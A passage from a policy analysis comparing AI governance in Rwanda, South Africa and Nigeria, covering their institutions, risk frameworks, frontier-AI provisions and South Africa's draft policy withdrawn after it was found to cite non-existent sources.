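| RURA | Promote and update the ethical guidelines, run sandboxes, convene regulators | None over AI under the policy; it can regulate utilities under other laws |
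| National Cybersecurity Authority | Register cloud providers and supervise data protection | Yes, under the data protection law |
| Data Protection Office, within the cybersecurity authority | Oversee how organisations handle personal data | Yes, under the same law |
| Ministry of ICT and Innovation | Add ethics duties to government digital departments, help write rules for buying AI | Over public bodies |

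Despite its name, the Responsible AI Office leads none of the plan's seven activities on ethics. RURA leads six and the ministry leads the seventh. The office's first tasks as lead body are tax relief for employers who retrain their staff and a calendar of AI meet-ups. It also monitors and evaluates the policy that it coordinates, so it would be assessing its own work.

The seventh activity has a similar problem. The recommendation is for a network of AI ethics officers across government, but the plan makes this an extra duty for the departments of chief digital officers. These departments' main job is to bring new technology into their ministries, and an official who has spent a year working on a welfare system is badly placed to argue for delaying it.

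The strongest legal power comes from Law No. 058/2021 on personal data and privacy. *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, a 2026 policy brief from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), treats this law as the legal foundation for trustworthy AI in Rwanda. The law requires organisations to get consent to use personal data, keep it secure and explain how they use it. The Data Protection Office could act against a recruitment company that trained a model on CVs without permission, but it would have no obvious grounds to act against a model that helps someone write malware, since that may involve no personal data.

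The cloud provisions come closest to being relevant to frontier AI. Local and foreign cloud providers must register with the cybersecurity authority, and the plan schedules an audit of their compliance with regulations and standards. Training a very capable model takes a great deal of computing power, so a register of those who sell it is a reasonable start for a government that wants to know who is training one. At present the audit covers the providers' own compliance, not what their customers run. If Rwanda does come to host very large data centres, as the ministry hopes, the cybersecurity authority would also need the power to ask what customers run.

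### What became of the office and the guidelines

The ministry recommended setting up the Responsible AI Office during the policy's first year. In the June 2024 article on allAfrica, Muvunyi said that the ministry had established "an AI office" to make sure AI was implemented responsibly. The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report*, published in 2026 by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, also describes the Responsible AI Office as established, but it cites only the policy, which proposes the office. The OECD's entry on the policy, *The National AI Policy* (2025), lists the office among the bodies responsible for implementation but describes its monitoring work in the future tense. In December 2025 the entry recorded that nobody had yet evaluated the policy.

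A small office probably existed from about 2024, but there is little public record of what it did. By the minister's account, it did not coordinate the government's work. Ingabire told The New Times in June 2026 that several institutions were each doing important AI work, "yet none holding a single mandate" to lead it. The 2024 article shows some of the confusion. It assigns implementation of the policy to the Rwanda Information Society Authority, the government's IT agency, although the policy had assigned it to the Responsible AI Office.

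Sources disagree on whether the guidelines have been published. The ministry lists them among the policy's highlights as published, under the title "Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence". But a UNESCO specialist quoted in The New Times described them as still awaiting publication, and another New Times article quoted a speaker named Mushimire saying that Rwanda "will develop" ethical guidelines on privacy, transparency and fairness. The second article links to the 2024 report on Rwanda's AI rules, so it came out at least a year after Cabinet approved the policy. Mushimire may have meant new rules under a revised ICT law rather than RURA's document. The principles are public, since officials and lawyers discuss them by name, but it is much less clear that companies had a settled text to follow.

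UNDP's brief suggests that much remained to be done three years after the policy was approved. It recommends putting the implementation plan into operation, writing guidelines for sectors such as health and finance, and adding regular audits and risk assessment protocols to national governance. The dangers it names are bias, unaccountable decisions, cybersecurity threats and unequal access, so outside advisers were not pressing Rwanda on advanced AI either.

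Rwanda's most demanding AI rules come from its central bank. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (4 June 2026) require banks and other financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess the impact of high-risk ones before deploying them and monitor them afterwards. Boards must decide how much AI risk they will accept. The central bank can expect compliance because it already supervises these institutions. Its guidelines protect customers and financial stability, and they bind the institution that uses a model, not the foreign company that built it. Still, they require an assessment before deployment, which the national policy doesn't, and other Rwandan regulators could copy this method.

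### The National AI Agency

The cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. According to iAfrica, it takes over the work of the ministry's AI office. The cabinet communiqué gave it the job of accelerating AI "development, innovation, adoption, investment and governance", a list that includes governance but is mainly about growth.

Official accounts differ on whether the agency's mandate includes safety. RADIOTV10's *Key things to know about Rwanda's newly established National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister's Office listed the agency's concerns as government transformation, research, skills, ethics, industry growth, commercialisation and global engagement. The New Times's interview with Ingabire gave nearly the same list, with "ethics and safety" in place of "ethics". Neither account defines safety. The minister also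 named five problems the agency is supposed to solve: slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing power, a shortage of talent and weak investment. Dangerous AI systems are not among them, so safety looks like an addition to the mandate rather than a reason for creating the agency.

Ingabire distinguished the agency from C4IR, which she described as a platform for policy innovation, regulatory experiments and governance. The agency will concentrate on implementation, infrastructure and deploying AI solutions. This suggests that C4IR will remain largely responsible for thinking about rules, although KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026) reported that the agency would also coordinate regulation. If so, the agency will have to both promote and restrain AI, and its leaders will be judged mainly on how well they promote it.

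On 27 October 2026 President Paul Kagame named the agency's chief operations officer, chief delivery officer and chief strategy and partnerships officer, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The new operations chief had been running the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which promotes AI projects in health, farming and education. None of the three titles covers safety or regulation, though the agency is only months old and could still add a safety unit at a lower level.

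The National AI Agency's legal basis is thin. *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*, from the business news site CAPMAD, reported that Cabinet had left governance, staffing and funding to later regulations and possibly legislation. The October report on the appointments and an opinion article that The New Times published in November both trace the agency only to the Cabinet decision, and neither cites a founding law or order. The opinion writer, Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argued in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that the agency can convene people and guide strategy, but that its authority to compel compliance is unclear. He also noted that the five ethical principles are policy commitments, not legal duties. On this evidence, the agency could ask a developer for its test results but could not require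 them.

Rwanda has more reason to ask AI companies for safety information than it did in 2023. In February 2026 the government signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for work in health, education and public services, as CAPMAD reported. Another project, with OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, has given health workers an AI assistant to use while examining patients. These deals give the government some leverage that its policy did not plan for, because a customer can make safety information a condition of the contract. The policy provides for guidelines on buying AI for the public sector, and these would be the obvious place for such a condition, whatever happens to the agency's statute.

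Rwanda may not have an AI statute for some time. The New Times reported plans to cover AI in a revised ICT law, and noted that the previous ICT law was proposed in 2008 but not approved until 2016. The government says it now has a faster process. Mugisha wants a separate AI Act that would make the principles enforceable, require developers and deployers to assess risks continuously, and give the agency enforcement powers. He is concerned about machines that can injure people, such as humanoid robots and imported cars with dormant self-driving features. A law written for those cases would need separate provisions for general-purpose models, which can cause harm from servers in another country.

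## South Africa: the 2024 policy framework and the withdrawn 2026 draft

### The framework's twelve pillars

South Africa's AI policy so far consists of a framework from August 2024 and a full draft that the government published and then withdrew in 2026. Before the framework, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released a planning document. According to Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Bowmans, some readers thought the document was a good first step, while others found it full of errors and unfinished thoughts. Critics also complained that it ignored the government's draft policy on data and cloud computing.

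News outlets reported on the framework in August 2024, but according to Creamer Media (2024) the department published it for comment on 25 October, which is probably why some writers date it to October. The department received 32 submissions. The framework starts from a "Futures Triangle", a planning method that weighs present pressures, hopes for the future and burdens from the past, such as unequal internet access. According to the OECD, the department derived twelve pillars from this analysis, though the technology site Hypertext (2024) counted nine.

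According to summaries by the law firm Michalsons and the consultancy ITLawCo, the twelve pillars covered skills, infrastructure, research, government's own use of AI, ethical guidelines, data protection, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional conduct, and cultural and human values. The safety and security pillar dealt with cybersecurity for AI systems and with frameworks for finding and reducing risks. The human control pillar called for people to oversee critical AI decisions.

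None of the framework's twelve pillars deals with large-scale misuse or loss of control. The closest it comes to a commitment is an aim to develop risk frameworks, but it doesn't specify which risks they should cover. It also gives no regulator or other named body a duty to act on safety. Hypertext described it as a set of surface-level objectives that called for no specific policies, so there was little to assign. The department's task was to write the policy.

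### The draft of April 2026

Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment on 25 March, and the department published the 86-page text in the Government Gazette on 10 April. The department kept all twelve of the framework's pillars as "building blocks", added one on start-ups and one on international cooperation, and grouped the fourteen under six new pillars. It also listed the AU's continental strategy among the texts with which South Africa should align.

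The department called the draft a "point of departure" and left much of the wording open on purpose, so that industry and experts could supply the definitions. This makes the draft hard to judge, because a gap might be something the department chose to leave out or something it expected the public to fill in.

The department proposed to sort AI systems by how much harm they could do, drawing partly on the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses and sets strict rules for high-risk ones. The draft's timetable refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risk, but the department did not define these levels.

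The word "unacceptable" appears only in that timetable. The South African department promised draft rules on unacceptable risks but gave no examples, whereas the European act lists the practices it bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour. The closest the department came to a ban was writing that developers must not let AI systems exploit children's behaviour for commercial gain.

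The high-risk tier is more detailed. It includes systems that control water, energy grids and emergency responses, and systems that make decisions about consumers. Elsewhere the department treated credit scoring, law enforcement and health care as high-risk settings. The draft would require understandable explanations, bias tests, audits and independent certification for such systems, but it includes licensing before deployment only as an option. The medium and low tiers have no examples or duties of their own, although the department wanted human rights and gender impact assessments for all AI systems.

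The department planned to phase in the rules over three financial years.

| Financial year | Planned steps |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | Finish the policy; publish draft rules on unacceptable risks; start on guidelines |
| 2026/27 | Publish guidelines; bring in the main high-risk rules; draft rules for medium and low risk; adopt sector strategies; begin to design the new institutions and secure funding |
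| 2027/28 | Carry out everything else |

South Africa's financial year ends on 31 March, so the draft's first year ended ten days before the department gazetted it. The second year has a more serious problem, because the rules for high-risk uses would have arrived while the department was still designing the bodies to enforce them and looking for money to run them.

### What the draft contains on frontier AI

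The department did address frontier AI, in two sentences on "highly capable AI foundation models". They are easy to miss because they come at the end of a passage about start-ups, postgraduate data and open-source tools, in a building block on research and innovation. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run. The department wrote that some of these models present "unpredictable risks" and need their own regulatory thresholds, and that further policy work would follow.

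This is a better starting point than the AU's undefined reference to "advanced and complex" systems, because it identifies the model itself as a source of risk, separate from its uses. It also anticipates stricter rules above some threshold. But the department did not say whether the threshold would be based on computing power, test results or number of users, or who would set it. In a later passage on possible legislation, it suggested introducing legal protections first for applications, where people's safety and rights are most affected, and then for models and infrastructure. That order makes sense for a biased credit-scoring tool, but it would delay rules for the makers of general-purpose models.

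The department wanted critical systems to have built-in "safety brakes" and to stay under human control at all times. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing loss of control. It would apply to an AI system that runs a water plant, but not to an AI agent that nobody had classed as critical. The department also counted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people have rated highly, as a form of human control. This training shapes how a model tends to behave, but it doesn't give an operator any way to stop the model later, and a South African hospital or bank that buys a finished product from abroad can't apply it.

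The department mentioned autonomous weapons once, in a definition of AI. It did not use the terms "frontier AI", "catastrophic", "existential" or "loss of control", and it did not discuss biological misuse.

| Hazard | Mention | Commitment | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable general-purpose models | Yes, as "unpredictable risks" | Further policy work and separate thresholds | Nobody |
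| Loss of control | Indirect, through human control of critical systems | Safety brakes in critical systems | Nobody specific |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly attacks on AI systems and data | Cybersecurity protocols | Nobody specific |
| Biological misuse | None | None | None |

The cybersecurity passage deals mainly with attackers who break into AI systems or alter their behaviour, rather than those who use AI to break into other systems. The department named "misuse of AI" as a strategic risk but did not develop the point. It did propose crisis response protocols and playbooks, which a future drafter could extend to an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

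### The seven proposed bodies

The department proposed to create seven bodies.

| Body | Main task |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate the policy, bring interested groups together and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge decisions made with AI and obtain redress |
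| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to tell who is liable |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety and write guidelines and playbooks |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track how efficiently public services work |

The Commission would have been the central body, and some of the others could have been part of it, so there might have been fewer than seven separate new organisations. The monitoring centre would have used AI to track government services, which has little to do with controlling AI.

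The Ethics Board and the Regulatory Authority overlap. Both would work on fairness. The department made the board responsible for enforcement, though the board might have been set up as a non-profit company, which can't fine anyone unless a statute gives it that power. The details were also unsettled. In one passage the Regulatory Authority becomes a "Council", and another adds an independent oversight body to certify high-stakes systems, which was already the authority's job.

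The Ombudsperson would have served individuals. A job applicant rejected by an automated system, for example, could have asked the office to look at the decision. South Africa's data protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated profiling and seriously affect a person, but a dedicated AI office might have been easier for the public to find and use.

The department modelled the Superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured in road crashes. Every driver buys fuel, so the state can collect that levy at the pump, but the department did not say whether developers, the companies that use their systems, or taxpayers would pay into the AI fund.

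The **AI Safety Institute** was to work with similar institutes abroad on the science of AI safety and to write, update and distribute guidelines, standards and playbooks. It was not designed to test advanced models. Its research could have included experiments on models, but the department gave it no right to obtain a model from its developer, no duty to evaluate one before release and no power to stop one. The Regulatory Authority was to handle certification and audits, and its audits were to cover fairness, gender and human rights. A general-purpose model could therefore have passed every specified check and still helped a user plan a biological attack.

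An institute that mainly writes guidance could still be useful. South Africa has no frontier developer and would struggle to pay for the kind of testing that Britain's AI Security Institute does. A small team that read foreign test results and explained them to the local electricity regulator or central bank would cost far less. The department would have needed to assign the institute that task explicitly and arrange agreements for access to results that developers and foreign institutes keep confidential.

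### A failure in a hospital

Suppose a public hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The system places a woman with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, near the bottom of the queue. Staff follow the ranking, and by the time a doctor sees her, she can no longer recover fully.

As a public body, the hospital would have needed a human rights impact assessment before the system went live. Health care is a high-risk setting, so the Regulatory Authority or the separate certifying body would probably have had to certify the system. The hospital would also have had to name an accountable official and make sure a person could overrule the ranking. If staff had followed the ranking without question, the hospital would be partly responsible for the failure.

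On the night of the accident, the hospital would have had to act on its own. The draft does not require anyone to report an AI accident. It proposes mandatory reporting of AI deployments in the public sector, but those reports would not show which systems have failed. Nobody would have had to warn other hospitals that use the same product, though such a warning is probably the most urgent step for patients.

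Afterwards the patient could have asked the Ombudsperson to review the decision and arrange redress. The Regulatory Authority could have audited the system. If the system had misjudged women more often than men, the South African Human Rights Commission would have had reason to investigate. The department gave no role to South Africa's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the obvious body to decide whether the product should stay in use. The Safety Institute might later have written a playbook on triage systems, and the Ethics Board might have revised its guidelines.

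If the hospital had ignored known warnings, the patient could claim from the provincial health department under ordinary negligence law. If the software was defective, the supplier might owe money to her, or to the hospital under its contract. The Superfund would pay only if nobody could establish which of them was responsible. That could plausibly happen with a system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, and the fund would spare her years in court. The communications department did not say how much she would receive, whether she could still sue, or whether the fund could recover its money from the supplier. If it couldn't, a supplier might be better off financially when the cause of an accident was never established.

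The scheme would work much less well if the harm reached many hospitals at once, for example after an update to the general-purpose model that all their systems ran on. Certificates cover individual applications, and the Ombudsperson handles individual complaints. The crisis protocols might have helped, but the department had not written them or chosen anyone to lead the response.

### The false references and the withdrawal

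News24, a South African news site, reported in April 2026 that some of the academic sources among the draft's 67 references did not exist. At least six entries cited journals that do not exist or articles that the journals had never published, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*. The editors of *AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy* confirmed to News24 that their journals had never published the articles credited to them. Language models often invent articles with plausible titles and attribute them to real journals.

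Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions from companies, universities and individuals on the 2024 framework. Excluding these raises the share from six in 67 to six in 39, or about 15%.

On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said that an internal inquiry had confirmed the fictitious sources and that he was withdrawing the draft. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's credibility, SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported. Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal became public on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported the Gazette notice on 15 June.

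Malatsi signed that notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), on 4 June, and it took effect on publication on 12 June. The deadline for public comments had passed two days earlier, so the consultation formally ran for its full sixty days, even though the minister had disowned the draft in April.

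In May, Malatsi told MPs that internal checks had missed the problem until News24 exposed it. He admitted a "massive oversight" and a failure to disclose that staff had used AI on the references, according to TechCentral's *Hallucination-hit AI policy delayed to January 2027* (2026). The department suspended two officials as a precaution during an investigation. Khusela Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, accused the minister of looking for a "scape-bot". Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a member of Malatsi's party, defended him.

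### What the false references do and don't discredit

Somebody put unchecked AI output into the draft national policy, and neither the department's reviewers nor the Cabinet process caught it. The draft would have required organisations to keep a person in charge of important AI decisions and name an official to answer for them, but the department evidently lacked an effective version of either safeguard. Malatsi has since promised to enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use and review how the department develops its policies.

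It is much weaker evidence about the proposals. The draft has 24 footnotes, which support definitions of AI and machine learning, the Futures Triangle and a passage from the OECD's principles. The last footnote is on page 21, before the department sets out the tasks of any of the new bodies. The three articles that the editors disowned appear only in the list at the back, so removing them would not change any of the draft's arguments.

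That is a weak defence, though, because it also means that the department cited no published evidence for the seven bodies, the risk tiers or the Superfund. The proposals rest only on the reasoning in the text, which has faults that a perfect reference list would not have fixed: a timetable whose first year had already passed, undefined tiers and two overlapping regulators.

### The case against the bodies

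The objection with the most political support is that South Africa already has enough regulators. Diko told TechCentral in July that the country did not need "a plethora of new institutions" and should strengthen the existing ones, with specific mandates. In TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* she named Icasa, which regulates communications; the Information Regulator, which enforces data protection; and the competition and consumer commissions. A forum has brought several of them together since 2024. Their work covers much of the harm AI does today. A lender's use of a discriminatory model, for example, is already a matter for the consumer and data protection authorities. A new body might spend its first years negotiating boundaries with them.

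Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the expert panel on the redraft. HeadTopics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, a summary of a TechCentral interview, reports that the panel asked whether a function was missing everywhere and would not fit sensibly into an existing body. By Rosman's test, the government should create something new only if both are true. He also said that the department itself had recognised that the seven bodies were not particularly feasible.

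Most of the seven seem to fail this test. A unit in the department could do the Commission's coordination, and the Human Rights Commission and the Information Regulator could take on the Ethics Board's work. Testing whether a general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen would pass, because none of the regulators that Diko named does it, but the draft's Safety Institute didn't have that function either. Removing the institute along with the other six would probably lose little of what the department had planned, but it would also remove the most natural place to add model testing later.

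The draft also has no budget for any of the bodies, and the department's entire budget for 2026/27 is R2.55 billion, which also has to cover its other work. Supporters can answer that the draft allowed several bodies to share one office and left the funding for the second year. That is a fair defence of a consultation text but would be a poor one for a final policy, particularly for the Superfund, whose costs nobody can estimate until the department decides which harms it covers.

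The technology investor Stafford Masie warned in an open letter that the government risked "regulating away" South Africa's place in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of infrastructure. The draft only partly supports this criticism, because the department proposed national data centres, shared supercomputers and tax breaks, and reserved the strictest rules for high-risk uses. But a start-up could not have worked out from the draft's seven bodies and four undefined tiers which rules would apply to it, and that uncertainty alone could deter investment.

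### The redraft, up to December 2026

Malatsi appointed the seven-member panel in May to review the draft, recommend changes and replace the flawed citations. Besides Rosman, it includes the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate, Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa, and members with backgrounds in law and digital governance. The panel is advisory, and according to HeadTopics, Rosman said that the government was free to ignore its advice and that members could criticise the process in public.

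Jeanette Morwane, the official in charge, told TechCentral that under a new, lighter approach the government would issue national guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy. She said that the original vision and principles remained intact, but would not say whether the government would keep the seven bodies. Sector strategies suit hazards confined to one industry, such as faulty triage software. But a general-purpose model can be used in every industry, and the health, energy and finance departments could easily each assume that someone else is monitoring it.

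The timetable has slipped several times. In May the department planned to reach Cabinet by November and publish for comment in January 2027. By September Malatsi was promising a new draft by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). The drafting team then had until 30 November to give the minister its text, and the department aimed to reach Cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The public will see the draft only after Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). A final policy is therefore unlikely before the middle of 2027.

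Parliament has had trouble finding out more. The department was due to brief Diko's committee on 17 November, but Morwane said she had no mandate to lead the delegation, and the committee postponed the item. At the same meeting a committee researcher, Khanyisani Xulu, proposed a separate AI Act, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. The proposal is not the committee's agreed position. The Act would ban AI practices that threaten constitutional rights, regulate other uses by risk, keep humans "in command" of significant decisions and coordinate the existing regulators through a forum. It would also require high-impact systems to show how they reached an output. MPs doubted whether anyone could realistically audit complex systems this way. Their doubt is reasonable for today's largest models, because even the developers can explain only part of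 what happens inside them.

The State Security Agency has a seat on the drafting team, which could suggest more interest in AI-assisted attacks. Rosman played this down, according to HeadTopics, and said the aim was to include every department that might otherwise have written its own policy. His public comments have concentrated on employment. He expects AI to eliminate "ridiculous numbers of jobs" but thinks the policy can't yet fully address this (van Rooyen, 2026, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*). He has also discussed more extreme dangers, including who answers "when AI goes rogue", in TechCentral's *TCS* (2026), a video interview published on 4 December. It was not public by then whether the redraft covers this.

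In the meantime South Africa has no AI statute and no AI policy in force. iAfrica's commentary on the redraft, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, notes that private contracts decide much of who bears the loss when AI fails, often on terms that foreign suppliers wrote for other markets. King V, the country's corporate governance code, recommends clear accountability for AI and a way for people to override it. Without an Ombudsperson or Superfund, the patient in the hospital example would need a lawyer, and her case could depend on a software contract she had never seen.

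## Nigeria: the National AI Strategy, from the 2024 draft to the 2025 text

### What changed between the two versions

Nigeria's draft, unlike South Africa's, became a published strategy. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy wrote the draft after a four-day workshop in April 2024 with more than 120 participants. One of the workshop's eight groups dealt with safety and regulation. The draft's explanation of where it placed each group's goals covers the other seven groups but includes safety only as a label in a diagram.

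The detailed account of risk below comes from the 2024 draft. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), written for Digital Policy Alert and the group AI Safety Nigeria, surveys the country's AI rules as of July 2026. That survey, the OECD's summary of the September 2025 text, and the text's own lists of references and contributors indicate how much of the draft the ministry kept.

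| Point | August 2024 draft | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024–2028 | 2025–2029 |
| Initiatives | 32 | 34, by Buza and Taha's count |
| Risk categories | Economic, ethical, societal, AI model | Economic, ethical, societal, technical |
| AI Ethics Expert Group | Proposed | Proposed |
| Independent AI regulator | Proposed | Proposed |
| National AI risk management framework | Proposed | Proposed |
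| References | 72 | 73 |

Judging by the reference lists, the ministry changed little on risk between the 2024 draft and the 2025 text. It numbered its sources roughly in the order it cited them, and the two lists are identical from the thirtieth reference to the seventy-second, which include every source in the draft's chapter on risk. The extra entry at the end of the 2025 list is a data governance framework. The ministry could have rewritten passages without citing anything new, but the thirtieth reference comes only two pages later in the 2025 text than in the draft, so there was probably no room for a new chapter on frontier AI.

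The first *International AI Safety Report* came out eight months before the ministry published its final text, but it is not among these references. The omission is unlikely to be due to ignorance of the report. Olubunmi Ajala directs the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), and the 2025 text credits him with "modelling" the strategy. Olubayo Adekanmbi runs Data Science Nigeria, a training organisation that also helped write the strategy. Both took part in the safety report's advisory process, according to NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), the government's review of the strategy's first two years.

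The choice of contributors may explain more. The ministry thanked about 150 people, mostly academics and people from technology companies. Seven worked for Huawei, five each for Meta and Microsoft, three for Amazon and two for Google. The list also includes Joris Cyizere of the Kigali centre that supported Rwanda's policy, but none of Nigeria's security services. A consultation with this group was likely to produce more about adoption than about attacks on the power grid.

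The draft's implementation plan consisted of four headings (governance, milestones, monitoring and funding) with no text under them. The ministry has probably filled some of this in, because the OECD records a monitoring mechanism in the 2025 strategy.

### Twenty-five dangers and six obstacles

Consultants supplied most of the draft's analysis of risk. The ministry took its division of national-level risks into economic, ethical and societal ones from PwC. It took its list of concerns about data integrity, statistical validity, model accuracy and reliability from KPMG's 2023 survey of executives in the United States. It also cited a McKinsey list of unintended consequences, some of them malicious, and a World Economic Forum survey in which chief risk officers warned of substantial harm.

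The ministry combined these into a figure with 25 risk factors in four categories. Many are familiar, such as job displacement, loss of privacy, misinformation and economic inequality. Others, such as being "unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment), are risks to a company and make little sense in a national strategy.

Four of the 25 factors are much closer to advanced-AI hazards: existential risks, an AI arms race, "goal alignment risk" and "value alignment risk". An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the values people intended. A failure of alignment in a very capable system is one of the main ways people could lose control of it. PwC files goal misalignment under ethics, next to a lack of values, and the ministry repeated this without explaining the term. The ministry also scored all 25 factors for probability and impact but did not say who had assigned the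 scores or on what evidence.

One citation suggests that the drafters did little with this material. To support a claim that nations with better AI strategies will "win", the ministry cited "A Race to Extinction", a *Harvard International Review* article on how competition between great powers makes AI existentially dangerous. The ministry listed the arms race as a danger but also argued for joining it, writing elsewhere in the same chapter that the leaders in applying AI "will rule the emerging world".

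The ministry proposed remedies only for a separate set of six risks, which are obstacles to the strategy itself.

| Obstacle | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Examples of the ministry's remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little funding | Medium | High | High | Public and private money; cost-effective priorities |
| Too few skilled workers | Medium | High | High | Training, university degrees, foreign talent |
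| Public distrust over bias and privacy | High | High | Extreme | Ethics principles, clear rules, awareness campaigns |
| Data breaches | Medium | High | High | Encryption, access controls, cybersecurity spending |
| Slow adoption by companies | Medium | Medium | Medium | Tax incentives, showcase projects |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High | Continuous monitoring of AI trends |

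None of the remedies addresses existential risk, the arms race or alignment. The only risk rated "extreme" is that the public will distrust AI, and one of the remedies is a campaign to build trust. Bias and privacy violations therefore appear in the table mainly because they might slow adoption. Two years later, distrust looks like a poor choice for the top risk. NCAIR cites a survey by Google and Ipsos in which 88% of Nigerian adults reported using AI chatbots, against a global average of 62%. That figure can hardly describe the whole population, given how low adoption is across most of Africa, but it doesn't suggest that the public needs persuading.

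An earlier passage of the draft gives more conventional safety advice. Drawing on an article in a magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, the ministry named accuracy, bias, transparency and governance as the main factors in assessing AI risk. It warned that AI errors could injure individuals or "humanity at large", and it recommended testing, monitoring, audits, human oversight and learning from safety practices in transport and health care. In aviation, those practices include certifying aircraft before they carry passengers and having independent investigators examine crashes. The ministry proposed an ethics assessment for AI projects before deployment, but no comparable body to investigate accidents.

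### The NIST framework

The ministry recommended only one method by name, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI in any industry, and consists of four functions.

A Lagos bank might want to use AI to detect fraudulent transfers. Under **Govern**, the board decides who answers for the system and how many mistakes it will accept. Under **Map**, staff write down what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, such as freezing the account of a market trader who receives many small payments. Under **Measure**, they test how often this happens and whether it affects some groups of customers more than others. Under **Manage**, they rank the problems, fix the worst and withdraw the system if they can't. Govern applies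 throughout, and the bank repeats the other steps as the system or its customers change.

The ministry's summary of the NIST framework lists six characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity, security, privacy, transparency, explainability and fairness. NIST lists seven. The summary leaves out "safe", which means that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. This was probably a copying error that nobody noticed before the draft was released.

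The ministry summarised the NIST framework's four functions under the heading "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria", but did not apply the framework or assign any of the functions to a Nigerian body. It then turned to the consultants' surveys. Its own procedure for the six obstacles has different steps (identify, assess, mitigate, and monitor and review). Buza and Taha report that the 2025 text still refers to the framework, along with UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which Nigeria signed.

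This method is harder for a state to apply than for the bank, which can examine its fraud detector and switch it off. The Nigerian government is mostly worried about systems that belong to others, and it cannot measure a model on an American company's servers unless the company lets it. It would need a law, a purchase contract or an agreement with a foreign testing institute before it could begin the Measure function.

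Risk tolerance is also harder for a government to set than for a bank. A bank's board can choose an error rate for the bank, but a government choosing an acceptable risk of AI-assisted attacks on the electricity grid decides for everyone who depends on the grid, and it has to get several regulators to agree.

The framework also does not reach people who have no wish to manage risk, such as a criminal group that uses an openly available model to find weaknesses in hospital software. To counter such a group, the state needs police, better-protected infrastructure and a plan for the first hours of an attack. It may also need licences, penalties and a duty to report accidents, which voluntary guidance cannot impose. The draft filled few of these gaps. It promised spending on cybersecurity but no emergency plan or reporting duty.

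The framework would still be useful for the government's own AI. NCAIR's review describes Service-Wise GPT, an assistant that answers federal civil servants' questions about rules and procedures. The civil service could apply all four of the framework's functions to it without a new law, because the government is the organisation in charge.

### Advanced-AI hazards at the three levels

Applied to the draft, the test of mention, commitment and assignment gives a lopsided result.

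| Hazard | Mention | Commitment | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Existential and alignment risks, unexplained | None specific | Nobody |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly data theft and attacks on AI systems | Data security measures and investment | Nobody |
| Biological or chemical misuse | None | None | None |
| AI arms race | Named, unexplained | None | Nobody |

Nigeria's strategy mentions existential risk, while neither Rwanda's published policy nor the 2026 South African draft contains the word "existential". The African Union's single line on existential risk is stronger on paper than Nigeria's because it gives the Commission a task.

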